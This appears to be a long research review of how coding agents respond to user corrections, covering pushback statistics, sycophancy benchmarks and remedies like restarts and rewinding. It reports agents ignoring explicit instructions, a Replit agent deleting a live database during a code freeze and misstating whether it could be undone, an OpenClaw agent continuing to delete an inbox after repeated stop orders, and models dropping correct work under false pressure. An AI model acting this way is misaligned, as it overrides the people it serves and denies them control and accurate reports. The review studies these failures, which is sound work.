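These categories are broad. "Actually, let's do X instead" counts as a correction, so an agent can be corrected after doing exactly what the user asked. *SWE-WhatIf* uses a narrower definition, which excludes requests for the next step and information the agent could not have had.

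The labels are also unreliable. A small model, Qwen3.5-9B, sorted the messages, and on a test set of 100 it agreed with human annotators 79% of the time about whether a message was pushback at all. If it mislabeled the same share of the whole collection, with every error in the same direction, the true rate could be as low as 25% or as high as 67%.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code interrupted it in about 5% of turns, and experienced users in about 9%. These rates are much lower than 50%, but they exclude complaints made after a turn had ended. The two studies' rates for interruptions alone are fairly close.

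The remaining difference may come from who the users were. Anthropic studied Claude Code users in general in late 2025 and early 2026. *SWE-chat* covers developers who agreed to publish their logs from January to September 2026, and about 16% of its sessions come from the company that makes the logging tool. Supervision also matters, because experienced users more often let Claude Code act without approving each step, which gives them more occasions to interrupt it.

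Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, while *SWE-chat* found the reverse. *SWE-chat* appears to count only questions the agent asks through a special tool. Anthropic lists a wider range of reasons for stopping, including to offer a choice of approaches and to request a missing password.

Not every interruption is a correction, either. When Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause, it found that users had stepped in to give corrections or missing technical context in 32% of cases. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5%, the user had changed the requirements. Many interruptions also come before the agent has much work to abandon. In 14.7% of the interrupted turns in *SWE-chat*, the agent's last tool call was the one that ends planning, before it had changed any code.

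### What happens after the objection

Agents may fix each problem users raise and then make new ones, so frequent pushback does not show that they ignore feedback. The same is true of the correction counts in *SWE-Together*. Two objections in a row are also weak evidence, because if users push back on 46% of prompts for unrelated reasons, 46% of objections will be followed by another just by chance. A researcher has to check whether both objections concern the same problem.

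*SWE-chat* gives no such count. Its appendices include one clear failure, in which an agent kept changing the wrong setting of an animation despite the user's corrections and never checked its assumption. But the researchers found this session by reviewing the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings. The most common problems in those 50 were interruptions that ended the session early and work unrelated to the request.

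Most sessions went better. A model that rated each session from 0 to 100 gave 87.5% of them at least 50, which would be surprising if agents usually ignored half of what users told them. But the average rating is probably too high, because developers who abandon the agent's work altogether never publish the log. If 30% of all sessions, published and unpublished, ended that way and scored zero, the average would fall from 73 to 51.

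Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, tried to trace how complaints ended. They combined the first release of *SWE-chat* with a larger collection, making 20,574 sessions, and used GPT-5.4 to extract 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. Their figures give these outcomes:

| What the conversation shows | Share of episodes |
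|---|---|
| The agent fixed the problem after pushback | 8.5% |
| The developer took over | 0.5% |
| The agent corrected itself | 0.3% |
| No clear outcome | 90.7% |

The 8.5% is not a success rate, because developers complain when something is broken but often move on once it works, so many of the unclear cases may have ended well. Tang and colleagues emphasize that 91% of the visible fixes required explicit pushback, which is largely a result of their method. They sampled only episodes that contained pushback, so they did not count mistakes that an agent fixed before the developer objected.

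GPT-5.4 attributed 36% of episodes to an agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4% to an agent losing earlier context. Some agents kept breaking a rule, such as marking tasks as done only after the developer had approved them, despite repeated complaints. *Wink* (2026), a study of coding sessions that users disliked, also lists failure to follow explicit instructions as a common misbehavior.

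These figures suggest that forgetting explains only a small part of the problem, but they may understate its role. A chat log shows that a developer gave an instruction, but not whether it was still in the agent's context after compaction. The "instruction-following failure" label also covers cases that fit no more specific cause, and GPT-5.4's cause labels matched the human labels only 72% of the time. GPT-5.4 could not determine the cause of another 27% of episodes.

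Wrong diagnoses, the closest match to the agent in the shop, appeared in 12% of episodes. Agents most often made them by acting before they had gathered enough information. For example, some agents blamed a build failure on stale cached files when the fault was in one particular file. The study doesn't report how often agents kept such a diagnosis after the developer rejected it.

A session was also more likely to contain an episode if the previous session in the same repository had at least one (52%, compared with 34% if it had none). This could be because corrections don't last, but it could also be because some projects are harder than others or some developers complain more. To find out whether a correction lasts, an experimenter has to give the agent a new task in which the same correction applies.

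### Remembering a rule and following it

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, built such a test from one person's work with coding agents over about two months. In 32 transcripts of roughly a million tokens each, they found 142 cases in which they could pair a correction with behavior that went against it. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks, with 29 checks in total, and removed the user's preference from each task's prompt.

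In one paraphrased case, the user complained that the agent had left debug files behind again and told it to clean them up before stopping. The new task doesn't mention debug files, and the check is whether any remain when the agent finishes. The researchers ran six models with different kinds of access to the user's past corrections, which they drew only from the other 123 cases:

| What the agent received | Checks passed |
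|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Notes retrieved by a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| All 29 rules | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit checks | 70.1% |

The memory system, Mem0, retrieves up to five notes for each task and can miss the relevant one. Some of its failures are therefore like forgetting, because the correction never reached the agent. Missed retrieval can't explain the failures in the next two rows, where the rule was in the prompt and agents still failed about 45% of the checks.

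Another way to see this is to start from the failures without any rules. Agents then failed 68.4% of the checks, and showing them the relevant rules prevented about a third of those failures:

(54.0 − 31.6) / 68.4 ≈ 0.33

An agent may not take a rule into account at the right moment, even when the rule is in its prompt. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to carry it out, which may be a lapse of attention late in the task. Other agents recognized the rule but treated it as less important than finishing the job. A reminder just before the end might help the first group, but the second would need to give the rule more weight.

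The explicit checks raised compliance by 16 points over the relevant rules alone. They both stated more precisely when each rule applied and tested the agent's work against it, so the diagnostic can't show how much each contributed. The sample is also small, with 174 results in each row (six models on 29 checks), and all the preferences came from one person.

The diagnostic tests agents on later tasks. Each agent starts without the failed work that led to the original complaint, so it has no earlier course of action to defend. The test therefore can't detect escalation, but it provides a useful baseline. If agents break almost half of the rules they are shown even without earlier work to defend, an agent that ignores a correction at step 40 may not be doing so because of the first 39 steps.

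### Turning corrections into checks

Zhou and colleagues then built a system, also called TellOnce, that learns rules from corrections without retraining the model:

1. A model reads each user message and looks for a correction that should last. "Be detailed this time" applies only to the current task, while "from now on, be more detailed" becomes a rule.
2. The system records what the rule requires, where it applies and any exceptions. It compares the rule with those it already has, so that a later correction can revise an earlier one.
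3. It writes a check for the rule and tries it on three to nine examples. Ordinary code can check a word limit, but most rules need a model's judgment. If no check works reliably, the system keeps the rule as written guidance.
4. In later tasks, it shows the agent the relevant rules and checks its actions, files and final reply. It can block an action or ask the agent to revise its work, up to three times per user message in the main tests.

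In the test of TellOnce, simulated users corrected agents during a set of learning tasks. The researchers then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. ClawArena is a benchmark in which the information available to the agent keeps changing, and the MemoryArena tasks involve planning group travel. The table gives the share of responses that broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem is the memory system whose results were closest to TellOnce's.

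| Benchmark and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce's relevant rules as text | Full TellOnce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| MemoryArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
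| MemoryArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

For the two GPT models on ClawArena, most of the advantage over PGMem came from the written rules. Luna's violations fell by 24 points with the rules alone and by another 15 with checks. For Haiku, the rules made little difference but the checks lowered violations by 16 points. On the travel tasks, the checks added almost nothing. Task scores stayed about the same as without memory, so following the rules generally didn't reduce performance.

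The checks may look more effective than they are, because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, ran them and graded the final responses. The grader didn't have the results of the checks, but an agent that has revised its work until it passes GPT-6 Luna's checks will probably also get a good grade from GPT-6 Luna.

The researchers also tried the system on *SWE-Together*, where the feedback concerns how to complete the task and not a user's preferences. TellOnce learned from 60 tasks, and the agents then attempted 49 new ones. This test also shows how much feedback helps within a task, because the simulated user kept talking to the agent after its first submission:

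| Model | First submission | After the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 36.4 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with TellOnce | 38.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with TellOnce | 38.6 | 68.2 |

Lessons from earlier tasks raised the first submission's score by less than two points, though many lessons from one coding task won't apply to the next. Without TellOnce, messages during the task raised Luna's score by 21 points and Sol's by 26. Some of that rise comes from requirements the agents hadn't heard before, but agents that routinely ignored the user would not have improved this much.

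### A deleted database and a deleted inbox

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent and posting about it as he went. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On the ninth day, he discovered that the agent had deleted his company's live database during what he called a "code and action freeze". According to Fortune (2025), the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

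The agent admitted that it had acted without authorization, but its account of what happened is poor evidence. It said it could not undo the deletion, and Lemkin seemed to believe it, but The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described a way to restore an earlier version, including the database. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked", quoted by Tom's Hardware, is no more reliable. The agent may have lost track of the freeze, or it may not have treated its command as a change the freeze covered.

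A case from February 2026 includes direct orders to stop. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, had asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting her inbox anyway. Her screenshots, which Willison (2026) reproduced, show what she wrote from her phone:

- At 6:00 pm, she asked the agent what it was doing.
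- At 6:01, she wrote "Do not do that".
- At 6:02, she wrote "Stop don't do anything".
- At 6:03, she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW".

The agent kept running commands, including one with the note "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue had to run to her computer to stop it. The agent had deleted hundreds of emails, according to OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

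According to Yue, the method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the summary left out her instruction. Gizmodo reported that the agent later said it remembered the instruction and had "violated" it, which seems to contradict her account. But she had already asked it about the instruction by then, so its answer doesn't show what was in its context when it deleted the emails.

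Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after three new messages. The screenshots can't show whether the model had received them. The software may have held them back until the agent finished its current run, in which case the model had no chance to obey. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reports that readers told Yue OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but none of her messages consisted of that word alone. If the model did read her messages and carried on, this would be a serious failure to update, but nothing in the record suggests that the work already done was the cause.

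Neither case can show how often agents disobey. Both became news because the agent did something destructive and the user posted about it, whereas people rarely report an agent that stops when told to. If users sent ten million orders to stop, 100 public incidents could mean that agents ignored one order in 100,000, or that they ignored one in 100 but the results were mostly harmless and rarely reported.

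To estimate how often agents obey orders to stop, researchers would need a random sample of those orders, the agent's next actions, and proof that the model received each message. The interruptions that Anthropic and *SWE-chat* count can't be used for this, because interrupting Claude Code ends the agent's turn whether or not the model would have stopped on its own.

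## Giving way to wrong feedback

An agent that obeyed every correction would pass most of the tests described so far, but it would also ruin sound work whenever the correction was wrong. A test therefore needs both right and wrong corrections, and the proportion of each can affect which agent looks better.

Suppose a compliant agent accepts 90% of right corrections and 80% of wrong ones, while a selective agent accepts 70% and 10%. Assume that accepting a right correction fixes the work, and that the work is already sound whenever the correction is wrong. If 90% of corrections are right, the compliant agent ends up with good work this often:

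0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83

| | Accepts right corrections | Accepts wrong corrections | Accuracy if 90% are right | Accuracy if 50% are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant agent | 90% | 80% | 83% | 55% |
| Selective agent | 70% | 10% | 72% | 80% |

The compliant agent does better than the selective agent only when more than 78% of corrections are right. In the shop example, 32 of the developer's 38 objections (84%) were to plans that would have failed, so the compliant agent would suit that developer better. The developer who also objected to 40% of good plans would be right in 32 of 56 objections (57%) and would do better with the selective agent.

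If 90% of corrections are right, an agent that obeyed all of them would score 90% and beat both without judging any of them.

Researchers rarely measure how models respond to both right and wrong corrections. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) measured both in four small open models answering multiple-choice questions. After every answer, right or wrong, the user said they didn't think it was right and asked if the model was sure. This objection contains no information about the answer, so it only gives the model a chance to think again.

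With at most 96 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and repaired 12.3% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and repaired 43.2%. Since 66% of its first answers were right, the net change in percentage points was:

0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6 ≈ 5.7

A test that counted only abandoned right answers would have concluded that the longer replies made the model worse.

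### Stubborn and oversensitive at once

The latitude experiment by Kumaran and colleagues found both faults in the same model. The fictitious second model's advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank, and the model could either see its first answer or not. Most of the results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, which answered 2,000 questions under every combination of conditions. It changed its answer this often:

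| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of advice | 32.5% | 13.1% |
| Opposing advice | 85.0% | 39.2% |

The model was much less likely to change its answer when that answer was visible, and it never changed it when the advice was also blank.

The researchers also compared the model's final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal Bayesian updater. The differences, in percentage points, were:

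| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Opposes | −30 | +9 |

When the model could not see its first answer, it was well calibrated until it received opposing advice, and then it lost far too much confidence. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice changed it only 1.095 times as much. When the model could see its first answer, it was overconfident whatever the advice.

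The earlier example of a model that is 75% confident shows how both faults can operate together. An adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, so the model's confidence should fall by 18.75 points, to about 56%. If its answer is hidden and it overreacts by the average amount, its confidence falls by 48 points to 27%, and it switches. If its answer is in view, Kumaran and colleagues estimate that it still gives opposing advice twice the proper weight, but seeing the answer adds about 21 points:

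75 − 2 × 18.75 + 21 = 58.5

The model keeps its answer and ends up close to the ideal figure because two large errors nearly cancel out. This illustration is rough because it applies averages to one case, and the estimate of twice the proper weight assumes that seeing the answer adds the same amount whatever the advice. But it shows why a reasonable final answer is poor evidence that the model updated reasonably. If the pattern carries over to agents, an agent could become much easier to talk out of its earlier conclusions once they drop out of its context.

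Gemma's tendency to keep the visible answer also depended on whose answer it was. When the researchers said that it came from another model, Gemma changed it about as often when it was shown (33.2%) as when it was hidden (31.3%). Xiao and Yu looked for this effect of attribution by relabeling an agent's notes, but didn't find it. The tasks were very different, though, and a small model's tendency to keep a one-letter answer may be weak evidence of how a larger model treats a record of searches.

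Overweighting opposing advice isn't quite the same as sycophancy. The adviser was another model, not a user, and a model that simply tended to agree should have overweighted supporting advice too.

### Users who edit the code

In coding, a user can correct an agent by changing its files directly. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, SWE-Touch, in *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*. They took 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. For most of these tasks, they had a model write a small, plausible edit that conflicts with a correct repair.

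When the agent reaches the relevant code, the software applies the edit, and a simulated user who is confident but sincerely mistaken explains it. If the agent removes the edit, the software can apply it again, up to three times in all, and the user finally insists that the agent stop undoing it.

The share of tasks solved fell by an average of 7.7 percentage points across nine models. GPT 5.5 lost 1.3 points and Claude Opus 4.8 lost 1.8, while Qwen3-Coder-480B lost 16.5. Helpful edits made almost no difference to the seven models that received them, so the interruption didn't cause the drop.

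Tan and colleagues examined all 526 runs that failed with the edits on tasks the same model had solved without them. In 63.3% of these runs, the conflicting behavior introduced by the user's edit was still active at the end. The sample leaves out every run in which the agent dealt with the edit and solved the task, so this figure is not the rate at which agents accept bad edits. Some of the failures would also have happened without the edits. Based on the majority result of three runs, 215 tasks went from solved to failed when the edits were added, but 71 went from failed to solved.

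Nor does leaving the conflict in place always mean giving way to the user. In a separate test on four models, the researchers sent the messages without the edits, made the edits without the messages, or did both. The success rates changed by these numbers of points:

| Model | Message only | Edit only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
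| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

Adding an insistent user to the edit changed the result by at most 2.5 percentage points, or five tasks out of 200. The wrong code itself seems to cause most of the damage, and an agent may keep it because it never detects the conflict.

Some models did counter most edits. In a further sample of 90 runs, only ten per model, GPT 5.5 removed or worked against the last edit in nine runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 each did so in eight. The researchers chose equal numbers of successes and failures where they could, so the sample doesn't represent the models' usual behavior. Agents still failed in 18 of the 64 runs in which they countered the edit.

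All the edits in the main test were wrong, so an agent that automatically reversed every user edit would score well. It is also debatable whether an agent should override someone who has told it to leave their code alone. An agent that kept the edit and clearly explained the conflict would fail the test, but many developers might prefer that to having their work undone.

### Blaming an agent for sound work

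*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian et al., 2026) tests how agents respond to false accusations. In each of 365 tasks, the agent either completes some work correctly or inherits it, and is then told that the work has caused a problem. The files contain good reasons to keep the work, but the agent can't access the evidence that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for that evidence.

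Across 14 models, the share of runs in which agents damaged the work ranged from 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60% (MiniMax M2.7). In one case, an infrastructure leader blamed a fault on a website's security certificate setting. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that there was no replacement certificate and that deleting the setting would disable secure connections, but deleted it anyway.

Weaker models usually accepted the blame and then made the damaging change. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in about 20% of runs. In more than half of those, it had first cited the evidence for keeping the work, so a failure to find the evidence is unlikely to explain the damage.

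The results also give no sign that agents are especially attached to their own work. Agents used the evidence to resist an accusation about 7 points less often when they had just done the work than when they had inherited it. But the average damage was also about one point lower when they had just done the work. The two groups contained different tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive. Mao and colleagues tested no justified accusations, so their results don't show whether the most resistant models would reject those too.

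### Pressure over many turns

A person who disagrees may keep arguing. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a model play a mistaken user who argues for up to 25 turns and adapts each message to the last reply. The user believes either a false fact, such as that traffic lights detect cars by weight, or a stereotype. A run ends when the target model states the false belief as generally true in its own voice, which the researchers call a collapse. Each percentage comes from 100 conversations:

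| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The false-fact figures include between two and eight conversations per model in which the model didn't have the right answer to begin with. Claude Sonnet 5 both simulated the user and judged the replies, though its judgments matched a human's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

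Short tests miss many collapses, but these figures don't show that models become more likely to collapse as pressure continues. The totals can only rise with more turns, because each turn gives the model another chance to fail. GPT-5.6 Terra held out for five turns in 75% of the false-fact conversations. If it had kept failing at the same rate, it would have lasted 25 turns in 0.75⁵ ≈ 24% of them, for a collapse rate of 76%, but the actual rate was lower. The stereotype conversations are better evidence of a delayed effect, because Terra collapsed in none of them in the first five turns but in 20 by the end.

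A Bayesian updater could also change its mind in a long argument if it made the mistake of treating every objection as independent evidence. Suppose a model is 98% sure of a fact, or 49 to 1, and treats each of 24 objections as weak evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. Its odds fall to:

49 / 1.2²⁴ ≈ 0.6

That is a confidence of only 38%, even though one confused person made all 24 objections. Poor weighing of evidence could therefore cause confidence to collapse even without sycophancy.

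The models' written reasoning suggests that this is not the whole explanation. In the collapses where reasoning was available, it still included the correct position 50% to 89% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of belief. In the traffic-light conversation, DeepSeek described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning and planned a corrective note, but left the note out of its reply. Other cases may be less clear, because a model can mention a fact without giving it much weight.

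Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, used a Bayesian standard to separate deference from reasonable updating, though only with single prompts. They asked models for the probability of an outcome, such as how a negotiation would end, in three ways: with no opinion given, with a named third party expecting the outcome, and with the user expecting it. Because anyone's opinion might be evidence, they measured how much more the models' estimates shifted when the opinion came from the user than when it came from the third party.

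For Llama 3.2 3B, that extra shift was large enough to move a 50% estimate to 65%. For GPT-4o-mini, it would move a 50% estimate only to 52%, while the third party's opinion alone would move the estimate to 58%. Someone who compared only the first and last versions would have mistaken most of GPT-4o-mini's total shift for deference to the user.

The researchers also used each model's other stated probabilities to calculate what its estimate should have been. When a model had already moved too far, deference increased its error, and when it had moved too little, deference usually reduced it. This is almost unavoidable, because raising an estimate that is too low usually improves it. But deference can then hide a model's failure to update enough, just as one fault could hide another in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment.

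### One fault or two

An agent might reject right corrections and accept wrong ones because it can't tell good objections from bad ones. In that case, better checking would reduce both errors. Alternatively, the errors could have separate causes, with the agent biased towards its earlier work and also towards agreeing with whoever is objecting. Reducing only the first bias might then make the agent more likely to give way to wrong feedback.

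Some evidence supports the first reading. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) added a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user to tasks from six benchmarks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate on command-line tasks fell from 67% to 36%. In most cases where agents followed a suggestion, they did so without evaluating it. In Xiao and Yu's study, wrong guesses from users also misled some agents by changing what they searched for or read.

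But evaluating the suggestion wasn't always enough. In their reasoning on the customer-service tasks in *XYEval*, agents recognized a problem in 92% of runs on average. Three Gemini models failed to tell the user about the problem in 23% to 34% of the runs where they had noticed it. Better judgment would not help in those runs, because the models had already judged correctly and didn't act on it.

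To look for a common cause inside the models, Lee trained a probe, a simple classifier based on a model's internal activity, to predict which wrong answers the model would correct. He then tested whether the probe could also predict which right answers the model would abandon. It could when replies were short, and it improved on predictions from the model's confidence alone. That improvement disappeared when the model had room to finish its reasoning.

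Lee also altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it from giving way. The share of right answers it abandoned fell from 6.1% to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8% to 1.5%. He tested this only with the model answering immediately, so the result may not apply when it can reason first. These results suggest that a model forced to answer quickly has a general tendency to change its answer, which helps it correct wrong answers but also leads it to abandon right ones. When it can reason first, it can correct more mistakes without abandoning many more right answers.

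Kumaran and colleagues' experiment is still the strongest evidence that the two faults have separate causes. Hiding the first answer, or attributing it to another model, removed the tendency to favour it, but Gemma overreacted to opposing advice whether or not its answer was in view. A single weakness in weighing evidence would not easily explain this difference. For agents, the most likely explanation seems to be separate causes made worse by poor checking, but the evidence that an agent favours its own answer comes mainly from questions answered with a single letter.

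A direct test would give an agent right and wrong corrections at the same point in a task, with and without its earlier work in the context. If that work makes the agent resist corrections in general, removing it should make the agent accept more of both kinds. If the agent mainly struggles to weigh evidence, making the evidence easier to check should help it accept more right corrections and fewer wrong ones.

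## Ways to get an agent off a failing plan

A good remedy makes an agent abandon bad plans without also making it abandon good ones. Developers can edit the agent's context, which managers can't do with employees. They can also use methods that people use with each other, such as handing the job to someone new, interrupting with advice or deciding in advance when to stop.

### Editing the mistake out of the context

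Users normally correct a model in a new message, so the faulty work stays in the context alongside the correction. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested an alternative in which the user edits the model's answer directly. The user rewrites the faulty sentence and deletes any later text that depends on it, and the model continues from there. The mistake is no longer in the context, and the model doesn't have to interpret feedback about it.

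The researchers tried this on mathematics, science, coding and logic problems with open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. GPT-5-mini played the user. In most of the tests it had the right answer, pointed out the earliest serious mistake without revealing that answer, and then made the edit. In an additional condition, the model received the edited answer in a new message, with the whole earlier conversation still in its context. After nine rounds, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B had solved these shares of the problems:

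| What the model received | GPQA, Qwen | GPQA, Gemma | Mathematics, Qwen | Mathematics, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism in a message | 46.0% | 27.0% | 86.2% | 82.8% |
| The edited answer in a message | 61.1% | 51.6% | 85.8% | 84.6% |
| The edited answer, without the old conversation | 69.1% | 53.2% | 92.8% | 87.6% |

For Qwen on GPQA, the total gain divides as follows:

69.1 − 46.0 = (61.1 − 46.0) + (69.1 − 61.1)

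23.1 = 15.1 + 8.0

The first bracket is the benefit of having someone else make the repair, and the second is the benefit of removing the old conversation and letting the model continue directly from the corrected text. The second benefit was 1.6 to 8 points across the four columns, so failed work in the context probably does some harm. But the repair mattered more on the science questions, and a much stronger model than Qwen or Gemma wrote it.

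The editor was also unreliable. It made an appropriate edit only 40.6% of the time when correcting Gemma's mathematics. When it failed, it often fixed only part of the mistake or left in text that depended on it. A careful expert might get better results.

Deleting the conversation also has a drawback. On logic puzzles, Choi and colleagues compared models' answers when given the full history with their answers when given only the latest attempt and feedback. The full history helped models keep the parts they had right, but it made Gemma and Llama worse at correcting mistakes that the feedback had not mentioned.

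Fifteen people who had written scientific papers then used both methods to improve summaries. They preferred editing to sending messages, and preferred having both available. Some pointed out that editing is little help to someone who doesn't know how to fix the problem. In the shop example, the developer would have to find the step where the diagnosis went wrong and write a better one. Editing that step also wouldn't undo the agent's changes to the payment code.

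### Starting again with a fresh context

Replacing the decision-maker had the best evidence among the remedies for people, and starting a new copy of the agent is the nearest equivalent. *Why Retrying Fails* (2026) makes a mathematical case for this. Suppose a fresh attempt succeeds with probability 0.761, but an attempt with an earlier failure in its context succeeds with probability 0.113. The chances of at least one success in three attempts are:

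fresh context each time: 1 − 0.239³ ≈ 0.99

same context throughout: 1 − 0.239 × 0.887² ≈ 0.81

The advantage follows from assuming that a failure in the context makes the next attempt worse. The calculation also assumes that a task the agent has just failed is no harder than any other. But a failure is evidence that the task is hard, so a second fresh attempt should succeed less often than the first.

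*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested restarts on agents fixing software bugs. A small language model monitored each run by reading the task and the agent's last eight steps. When it predicted failure, the software stopped the run and started a new copy of the same agent. In one version, the new copy received nothing from the old run. In the other, it could inspect and apply the old run's code edits, but it didn't see the reasoning behind them.

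Without any restarts, Qwen3.6-27B solved 66.6% of the tasks. Clean restarts raised this to 66.8%, and restarts with the old edits raised it to 71.8%. The researchers' percentages imply that the monitor stopped 194 of 500 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded. The restarts then had these results:

| What the new copy received | Failures rescued, out of 114 | Successes lost, out of 80 | Net gain |
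|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the old run | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| The old code edits | 33 | 7 | 26 |

A clean restart rescued only 20% of failing runs and ruined almost as many good runs as it rescued. That 20% is well below the two-thirds of tasks the same model solves overall, so it is misleading to treat every attempt as equally likely to succeed. Offering the old edits helped mainly by protecting runs that the monitor should not have stopped.

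The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the version with edits let the old run finish making its changes. When the researchers cut the run off immediately, restarts lost 18.8% of the good runs instead of 8.8%. The extra work also meant that the version with edits used 44% more tokens than running the agent once, compared with 18% more for clean restarts.

Wang and colleagues passed code to the new copy of the agent because they had noticed that long written summaries led new copies back to the old reasoning. They give no figures for this, but Cheng and colleagues found something similar when they showed models wrong solutions. If the observation holds up, a developer replacing an agent should hand over its work but not its arguments for the plan.

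A developer can also send an agent back only part of the way. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that records an agent's context and files as it works. An agent that is stuck can choose an earlier point, and the software restores its context and files to that point and adds a note about what went wrong. Denver similarly decided to keep part of its baggage system and replace the rest.

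In one experiment, researchers took 50 runs in which an agent had repeatedly failed the same requirement. They told the agent that it kept failing and should try something different, then let one copy of each run continue and let another rewind to an earlier point. The copies that continued completed 4 of the 50 tasks, and the copies that could rewind completed 15. The warning alone was rarely enough, although the researchers had selected these runs because continuing had already failed.

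They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. On 82 engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 had these success rates:

| What the agent could do after getting stuck | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Restore files and context, with a note | 87.8% |
| Restore files but keep the old context | 65.9% |
| Restore files and context, without a note | 51.2% |
| Restore context but keep the changed files | 43.9% |
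| Only continue | 62.2% |

Keeping the old context lowered the success rate by about 22 points, which suggests that earlier work makes an agent more likely to stick with its plan. But the old context also describes file changes that no longer exist, which could confuse even an agent that would readily change plans. A similar mismatch may explain why restoring only the context was worse than not rewinding at all. The note mattered too, presumably because an agent with no record of a failure can repeat it.

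One of the tasks shows why a full restart can be worse than going back a few steps. The agent repaired a software library, then ran another program with the wrong setting and overwrote six test files. If it continued from there, it could not recreate the original files exactly. Restarting recovered the files but lost the repairs, and none of 26 restarts produced a complete solution. Rewinding to just before the mistake recovered the files and kept the repairs, and the agent finished the task.

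These tasks favor rewinding because many of them involve operations that an agent can't easily undo. But rewinding also did best on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks. There the agent completed 83.1% of tasks with rewinding, 78.7% by continuing and 70.8% by restarting with notes from earlier attempts.

Removing a failed attempt from an agent's context can also remove the evidence that it should stop. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) reports that removing a failed exchange exposed a stopping problem. Its next study tests whether restoring the exchange makes Llama 3.1 stop after errors it can't fix. *When History Is Multimodal* (2026) argues more generally that discarding history can free an agent to find a new solution but also loses evidence it may need later.

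### Hints while the agent is working

An instruction to look for contrary evidence can help before an agent has settled on an answer. Other systems wait until something seems to have gone wrong. *Wink* describes one that Meta uses to correct its coding agents. The researchers first used a language model to look for faults in about 42,800 sessions:

| Fault | Share of sessions |
|---|---|
| Did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
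| Repeatedly misused tools or ignored their errors | 14.0% |
| Made changes nobody had requested | 6.6% |
| Got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| At least one of these | 29.2% |

Newer models do not necessarily improve on every fault. Claude Opus 4.5 had fewer instruction-following failures than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it got stuck in loops in 3.6% of sessions, compared with 2.2% for Sonnet.

While an agent works, Meta's system checks its recent steps at regular intervals. If it detects a fault, it adds advice, which the developer doesn't see, to the agent's context. Another model then judges whether the agent has recovered, meaning that the fault does not return in the next 15 steps and the agent makes progress. Agents recovered in 90.9% of sessions with one piece of advice and 79.1% of sessions with several.

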